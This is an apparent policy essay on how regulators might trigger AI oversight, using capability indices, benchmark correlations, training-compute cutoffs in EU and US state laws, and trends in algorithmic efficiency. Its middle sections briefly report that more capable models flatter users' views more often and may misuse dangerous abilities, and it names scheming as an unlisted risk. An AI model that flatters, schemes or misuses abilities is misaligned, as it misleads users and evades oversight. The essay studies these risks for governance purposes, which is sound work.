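The index would need some changes before it could serve as a trigger. Epoch AI recalculates it as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. A rule with a cutoff of, say, 160 would have to specify a fixed version of the index, which would gradually go out of date. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

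### What the general factor leaves over

Ho and colleagues looked for patterns in their prediction errors. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern with principal component analysis. The first component gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variance. The second was only borderline significant. It represented models that were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, and the five models that best fitted this description were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

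Epoch AI then describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

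A catch-all trigger works much better in a deep world, where an unlisted dangerous ability would rise with all the others. In a contingent world, it would rise only if developers worked on something closely related. Anthropic's discovery that its models could predict changes to a virus's outer shell, without explicit training for the task, fits the deep world better. But virology is close to subjects that developers train models on, and a single case can't settle which world we are in.

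### Weapons knowledge, hacking and safe behaviour

The most direct estimates of r come from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers suspected that developers could pass off gains in general capability as progress on safety, so they checked how closely common safety benchmarks follow capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their results on 12 capability benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. They repeated this with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models that had a compute estimate.

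For dangerous knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They count knowing the answers as unsafe, so their correlations are negative. The table reverses the sign for these three tests, so a positive number there means more capable models know more of the answers. In the other rows, a positive number means more capable models get safer scores.

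| Test | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding flattery of the user's opinions | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
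| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |

Hazardous knowledge tests correlate with the combined capability score about as strongly as one would expect of any capability test. The 12 ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If every pair correlated to that degree, a thirteenth benchmark of the same kind would have a correlation of about 0.81 with the combined score. The correlations for the three WMDP tests are all at or above that level.

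This is good evidence for the shared-cause route, at least for knowledge. But even with a correlation of 0.875, the trigger in the worked example would miss about 46% of the dangerous models.

WMDP also overlaps with the general tests, because a model that has read more biology will answer more questions about both harmless and harmful biology. Carrying out an attack takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and that skill may correlate less with general test scores than WMDP scores do.

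Some evidence on practical skill comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested over 30 leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area it covers. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report.

The pace has since increased. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than that trend predicted.

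These results show that hacking skill and general capability have improved over the same period. That is weaker evidence than a correlation across models, because two unrelated abilities will both rise if developers work on both.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a version of Epoch's index for hacking alone. It put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. A cutoff based on that trend would therefore have given several months less notice than its designers expected. The jump does not prove that hacking ability has risen faster than general ability, because general ability may have jumped too.

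Most of the benchmarks in this cyber index measure how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had advanced at finding weaknesses, which is a separate skill. Companies with access to the model reported far more weaknesses than before, but they had also spent much more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Even a single entry on a risk list can therefore cover abilities that improve at different rates.

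Safe behaviour rises with general capability much less reliably than dangerous knowledge does. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish what a model knows from what it tends to do. More capable models were much better at recognising moral considerations, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models the opportunity to misuse dangerous abilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their general quality and how safely they behaved. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores, and models' hazardous biological knowledge seemed to be independent of their tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

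A general measure is therefore a better guide to whether a model could do something dangerous than to whether it would. Scheming, the earlier example of an unlisted risk, requires both an ability and a tendency. A catch-all trigger might identify models capable of scheming, but the evidence gives little reason to think it could identify those inclined to scheme.

### Why the correlations may be misleading

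Factor analysis works best with many independent cases, but language models are not very independent. Developers train them on similar text with similar methods, and many models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and reduced them to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. This barely changed the results, which is reassuring, but the remaining models still had much in common. A correlation found across them might not hold for models trained with a new method.

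Time is another common cause, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variance in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure that the share fell at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size, which according to Zhu reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

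How much this matters depends on what the trigger is for. If regulators want to know roughly when a danger will arrive, it may be enough that general and dangerous abilities both rise over time. If they want to pick out the dangerous models among this year's releases, the two must also correlate among models of similar age and ability.

The correlation will usually be lower among a single year's models than across all models. If r is 0.8 across all models, general ability contributes 0.64 to the variance in hazard ability and specific ability contributes 0.36. Among this year's models, general ability might have only half the spread it has across all models. Its contribution would then fall to 0.16 while that of specific ability stayed at 0.36, and the correlation would be about 0.55. General ability would be a much worse guide to which models have the hazard ability, even though the hazard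 itself had not changed.

The general factor also depends on the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight in their method. Some studies have found one factor and others three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict to failures to meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, including that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of ability. Nobody knows the full range of abilities AI models could have, so it is hard to tell whether a set of benchmarks meets that condition.

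A correlation across many models also doesn't guarantee that a particular model will follow it. Developers can remove a specific ability from a model, just as they can train one in. Ren and colleagues point out that WMDP's main use is to test methods of removing hazardous knowledge from a model. If such a method works, the model's score on WMDP falls while its general capability stays about the same.

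Researchers can't calculate the correlation between general capability and a danger nobody has identified. The hazards they have measured may be a poor guide to it, because these are only the ones somebody could imagine and turn into a test. Such tests often resemble existing benchmarks, so the measured hazards may follow general capability more closely than an unfamiliar danger would. Epoch AI suggests a partial check, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual and see whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

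Researchers can also treat a known ability as unknown. Zhu did this with four benchmarks of economically useful work, leaving out one at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. Three factors explained 81%, so a single average left out some useful information, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

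The test was easier than the real problem in two ways. Similar benchmarks of economic work remained among the 11, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a sharper test. The prediction method also had to learn from some models' scores on the missing benchmark before it could predict other models' scores, and no such scores exist for an unlisted danger.

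## Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute can be known before there is a model to test, unlike benchmark scores and capability indices. It is also easy to write into a statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that it was by far the most common basis for thresholds in existing AI policy.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to change the parameters after each prediction takes about twice as many. This gives a rule of thumb:

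training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European cutoff of 10²⁵ but well below the usual American cutoff of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

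Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or 1,000 running for a year. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real estimate has to account for the share of their capacity in use. A cloud company could apply this method without knowing anything about the model's design.

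Training compute is simple to calculate, but people disagree about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large run that gives a model its general knowledge. They argue that scaling laws describe this stage, that developers repeat later fine-tuning many times, and that fine-tuning typically used only about 1% as much compute. However, they wrote in 2024, before reinforcement learning became so important. European and Californian legislators chose to count later stages too, which has proved the better choice.

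Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to account for. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which guide its interpretation, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a developer who used Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens for a smaller model would add about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to the smaller model's total. That is less than a tenth of the European cutoff and about a fiftieth of the compute Meta used to train the larger model. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability, while its official total includes almost none of the compute that produced that ability.

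*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) identifies a similar gap for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, the rule of thumb gives a total 20 times larger with the first number than with the second. A literal count of operations would use the smaller number. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, recommends counting all the experts because the model's performance depends on all of them.

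Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method of counting compute isn't critical when the compute used in large training runs is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, an ambiguity of a factor of two equals about six months' growth. But a factor of 20 equals more than two years' growth, so a statute should at least settle the counting choices that change the total most.

### From compute to prediction error

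The argument for using compute as a proxy for capability begins with scaling laws, which researchers find by training models of many sizes and measuring their loss, or average prediction error. A simple form is

loss = E + k / Cᵃ

C is training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute could remove, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Researchers choose the constants k and a to fit their data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed version of the formula to over 400 language models. Their results imply that a is about 0.15 if a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text. Since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.7, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error.

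These scaling laws are less well established than the word "law" suggests. Hooker points out that researchers have had trouble replicating some of them, and that many are based on fewer than 100 models. They are least reliable when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, which is how a legislator would need to use them.

Even a perfect scaling law would not predict which abilities a model will have, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a particular skill. If mastering that skill cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.004. A tiny improvement on everyday prose would have the same effect. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different skills, and a new skill may barely change the loss curve the developer monitors. According to Hooker, the gains from making a model much larger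 are greatest on rare material, which is where a dangerous specialised skill might well appear.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic tests until scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Hooker reports that skill at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. But nobody can plot a curve for an ability until somebody has thought to test for it.

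So nobody expects a particular danger to appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and Hooker complains that none of the policies justified its number. The European Commission did give the general reason that the capabilities of models above the cutoff are "not yet well enough understood", as quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). This catch-all argument explains why regulators would want to look at the largest models of the day, but it would have supported a cutoff of 3 × 10²⁵ just as well.

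### The cutoffs at the end of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute cutoff in October 2023, at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower cutoff of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. No federal law has replaced it, but three states have adopted the 10²⁶ cutoff.

California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations before New York and Illinois did. Its legislature first passed SB 1047, which covered models above that threshold if the compute also cost more than $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, kept the threshold and dropped the cost test. New York's RAISE Act also had both tests originally, but the final version uses California's definition of the models it covers, according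 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois then used the same threshold in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Cutoff (operations) | Compute that counts | Status |
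|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Not specified in detail | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
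| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Original run and material modifications | Takes effect January 2027 |

The three states' agreement matters outside those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's view that the states are starting to create "a de facto national framework".

The European cutoff works differently from the American ones. The AI Act is meant to cover models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them, and the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A scientific panel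 can alert the Commission to models that the cutoff has missed.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the law covers a developer once it starts such a training run (text in the legal database AGORA, 2025). The law has no procedure for adding a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. In their findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that California might then need another law.

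### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for these cutoffs, but they defend them only as a first filter to select models for closer study. Other industries have similar filters. For example, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess the systemic risks they pose, without assuming that every platform of that size is harmful.

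They argue that compute has six advantages for this job. It tracks risk to some degree, it is easy to measure, it is hard to evade, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it spares small firms. Evasion is hard because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. No other measure they consider has all these features. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they take a lot of work, and testers can't run them until training is under way. Effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods, has the same drawbacks. There is also no agreement on which performance measure to base it on, so they advise regulators not to use it yet.

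Hooker mainly disputes the first advantage, pointing out that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. However, the two models differ much less in compute than in parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10²³, so Falcon had over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order, but by a smaller margin than parameter count does. Llama was also the newer model, and much of its advantage came from better data and methods. The next section covers how quickly these improve.

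The California report adds that the compute needed varies greatly with the kind of model. Hooker writes that a single cutoff may miss models for code or biology, which tend to need less compute. It may also flag a model that covers many languages merely for serving more people, because such a model needs more compute to do equally well in each language.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker overlooks the cutoffs' purpose, which is to serve as a first filter. She objects, for example, that two models with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. But a first filter doesn't rank the models it selects, and later tests can distinguish these two.

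Outside checks are also less certain than the list of advantages implies. Heim and Koessler have in mind checks by cloud companies, which can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where no independent cloud company can check. The California report warns that a rule may fail if each company alone decides whether it applies, as New York's experience with an earlier AI policy showed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given the good chance of getting caught. That is plausible for a run far above the cutoff, but less reassuring for one just below, where a favourable reading of an ambiguous rule might be enough to avoid triggering it.

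A compute cutoff protects small firms because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a final training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the European cutoff protects fewer small firms each year. But they could be worse off without any filter. Transformer argues that every new model would then need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which only the largest companies could afford.

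Inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce answers, is a newer problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the cutoff could become as capable as one above it if it gets enough inference compute for each answer. A model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Still, a cutoff that included inference compute would depend on how each user ran the model, which the developer could not know in advance. The paper tentatively suggests adding a second, lower cutoff for some systems. Transformer prefers to count reinforcement learning or inference compute as well, or to cover any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the cutoff. It calls the last option "a bit of a fudge".

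How much these weaknesses matter depends on the kind of error they cause. If a harmless model exceeds the cutoff, later tests can show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds on this ground, arguing that when developers only have to register a model, a mistake results in some extra paperwork. It adds that such thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

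When a compute threshold misses a dangerous model, the later tests never happen, so they can't correct the error. Small but capable models, distillation and heavy use of compute when a model is run all lead to such misses. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds is therefore much stronger against the objection that they flag harmless models than against the objection that they overlook dangerous ones. The best existing remedy is the EU's power to designate models below the cutoff, but someone must first notice that the model is dangerous, which is the hardest part when the risk is unlisted.

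Transformer avoids some of this difficulty by defending compute cutoffs only as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, such as help with biological weapons, when they first appear. These risks will probably appear first in the largest models, because frontier language models have consistently used the most training compute. The same reasoning applies to unlisted risks that come with general capability, but it covers only the first model with a dangerous ability, and smaller models may acquire that ability later.

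### Fixed and moving cutoffs

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Outside estimates put a few others above that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No model had officially reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The American cutoff of 10²⁶ was therefore above the frontier of the time, and the European cutoff of 10²⁵ was roughly at it.

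Neither cutoff will keep its position relative to the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. It also projects that the number of new models above each cutoff will increase every year. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. Reaching 165 would require growth of about 60% a year from there, much slower than the previous year's growth. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so these counts depend partly on outside estimates.

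One way to limit the growth is to define the cutoff relative to the largest training run so far. In the same forecast, a cutoff at a tenth of the largest run would catch a stable 14 to 16 models a year. This is a yearly intake while the 165 is a running total, so the gap is smaller than it looks. At 15 a year, regulators would have 60 models to oversee after four years. But the yearly workload would stay about the same instead of growing as it would under a fixed cutoff.

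If the largest run so far had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the moving cutoff would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, although Llama itself would have been well within scope when Meta released it in 2024.

Hooker also wants a cutoff that moves, but not one based on compute alone. She would have governments examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. Her precedent is the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. A steady supply of models to examine would also help new government institutes build expertise. If the cutoff were tied to the largest model, a single huge training run would raise it and release many other developers from their duties at once. Hooker's version is less sensitive to such a run. However, the top 5% depends on which models are ranked. Developers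 and hobbyists publish many modified models, and if all of them were ranked, the top 5% would be a very long list.

Moving cutoffs are also harder for developers to predict. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A fixed number does well on all three. With a relative cutoff, whether the law applies depends on the size of a competitor's largest training run, which may be secret.

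The more basic objection is that a model does not become safer because somebody else trains a larger one. Transformer suggests testing each new generation of models and raising the cutoff if nothing dangerous turns up. This is reasonable for a listed danger with a good test, but for an unlisted danger, a clean result may mean only that evaluators did not know what to look for. Raising the cutoff would then exempt the dangerous models. The main counterargument is that the first models of a given scale will have been in use for some time before the cutoff rises above them, so an unexpected danger may have come to light and society may have had time to adapt.

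Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a compute cutoff in either direction. One reason to lower it is that better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. But those methods, along with cheaper chips, also bring more small firms within the cutoff's scope, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators should also raise it if they learn that models of a certain scale pose little risk. Heim and Koessler therefore think regulators should be able to override even a cutoff that moves automatically.

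Existing laws leave changes to the thresholds to officials and legislators, under differing instructions. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier". As training runs grow, that instruction will tend to raise California's threshold. The department can only make recommendations, so the cutoff stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature changes it.

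## Why the same compute buys more capability each year

A fixed compute cutoff covers a smaller share of capable models as developers learn to get more from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a new method matches an older one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, the gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

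### How researchers measure efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, describes two main ways to estimate the gains. One is to choose a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls as new models come out. This method is easy to understand but often relies on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the requirement dropped that much every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

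The other way is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, the source of the common figure of "threefold a year". However, the model assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any one time. According to Epoch AI, one critic has argued that correcting such an assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

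Later estimates vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models' training compute with their time horizons and got about 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues got about sixfold from the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a separate line for each level of capability. Its title comes from a weighted average of those lines, but the median was 16-fold. The most recent estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four earlier ones and comes to about 2.5-fold. Half the weight in that figure is on the efficiency of running a finished model.

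| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI (overall judgement) | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Most of these figures mainly describe pre-training. Epoch AI's tenfold guess is meant to cover all of training, which is one reason it is higher than several of the others. Threefold is within every range in the table, but towards the low end of most.

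### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates treat efficiency as a single multiplier that applies to training runs of every size, but the gain from a new algorithm could depend on scale. In a hypothetical example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an algorithm is worth twice the compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but 1,000 times the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

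Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, swapped out its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

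They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. At a fairly easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a harder target, which took larger models to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could account for between 2012 and 2023.

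Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters. But if they are right, today's cutoffs may go out of date more slowly than the usual estimates imply. They imagine a developer that trains larger and larger models of one modern design. The developer's efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when the comparison is with LSTMs, because the design's advantage over them widens with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when the comparison is with ordinary transformers. Legislators set the current cutoffs with transformers in mind, so growth of this sort would not weaken them.

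Direct observations are harder to dismiss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, long after the field had adopted transformers. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Better data probably explains much of this. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain.

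*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence that past gains depended on scale, but suggests that developers may have looked for methods that work well in large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, a strict limit on compute might lead them to look instead for methods that help small models, and the limit would then become less effective faster than past trends imply.

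### How quickly a cutoff loses its hold

If the compute needed for some capability is C₀ today and falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and g is 3. The compute required drops below the American cutoff of 10²⁶ almost at once, and below the European cutoff of 10²⁵ after about two years and one month, when 3ᵗ = 10. After four years it is 10²⁶ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, including Epoch AI's best guess and the two ends of its range.

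| Annual fall | Time until the capability takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 years 4 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 2 years 1 month | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 1 year | 10²² |
| 50× | 7 months | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows why projecting the fastest estimates over several years is unreliable. A single A100 chip at full speed could perform 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in about 14 hours.

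Even the threefold rate greatly lowers the cost of a given capability. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about $70 million of compute. If efficiency triples every year and compute per dollar doubles every two years, training a model with the same capability costs about $220,000 after four years.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international ban on training runs above a compute cutoff. As dangerous models became possible with less compute, governments would have to keep lowering the cutoff and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

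### More developers catch up while the leaders move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps all developers, including the leading ones. The paper's definition of efficiency is broader than the one above because it also includes cheaper hardware.

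They illustrate this with three developers of different sizes. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and that requirement falls to a third each year. A large developer can use 10²⁶ operations, a medium one 10²⁵ and a small one 10²⁴. The large developer reaches the ability after one year, the medium one after 3.1 years and the small one after 5.2 years. By the time the medium developer reaches it, the large one can do with 10²⁶ operations what would take 3 × 10²⁷ today. The large developer may therefore have encountered other dangers that its competitors won't reach for years.

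The leaders also spend more each year, which widens their lead. Consistent with this, Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while better methods mattered more for small models that matched earlier levels of performance. But the lead can disappear if performance on a task reaches a ceiling and smaller developers catch up, or if a leader publishes its model's parameters, which gives others its abilities without any training.

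Because of these two effects, no single cutoff can keep catching every model with the ability in the example and also catch only the leaders, who are likely to meet new dangers first. The first goal requires a cutoff that falls threefold a year. The second requires one that rises with the leaders' training runs, and the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If both cutoffs start at 10²⁶ operations, after four years the falling one is at 1.2 × 10²⁴ and the rising one is at about 6 × 10²⁸, roughly 50,000 times higher.

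For unlisted risks, the rising cutoff makes more sense because it rises with the leading developers' models. Once someone identifies a new danger, rule-makers can add it to a risk list and evaluators can test smaller models for it directly. This works only if someone notices the danger before other developers catch up, which takes about two years in the example. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

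### Reinforcement learning after the main run

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter reported that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

This later training can add a lot of capability for little compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using that much compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

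The European and Californian rules do count reinforcement learning, but they count each operation equally. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and a tenth as many for reinforcement learning. The official total is 5.5 × 10²⁵, well below the American cutoff. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as if their compute had been multiplied by about ten. On those tests, the developer's model might match one pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, although part of the gain comes from reasoning for longer when answering.

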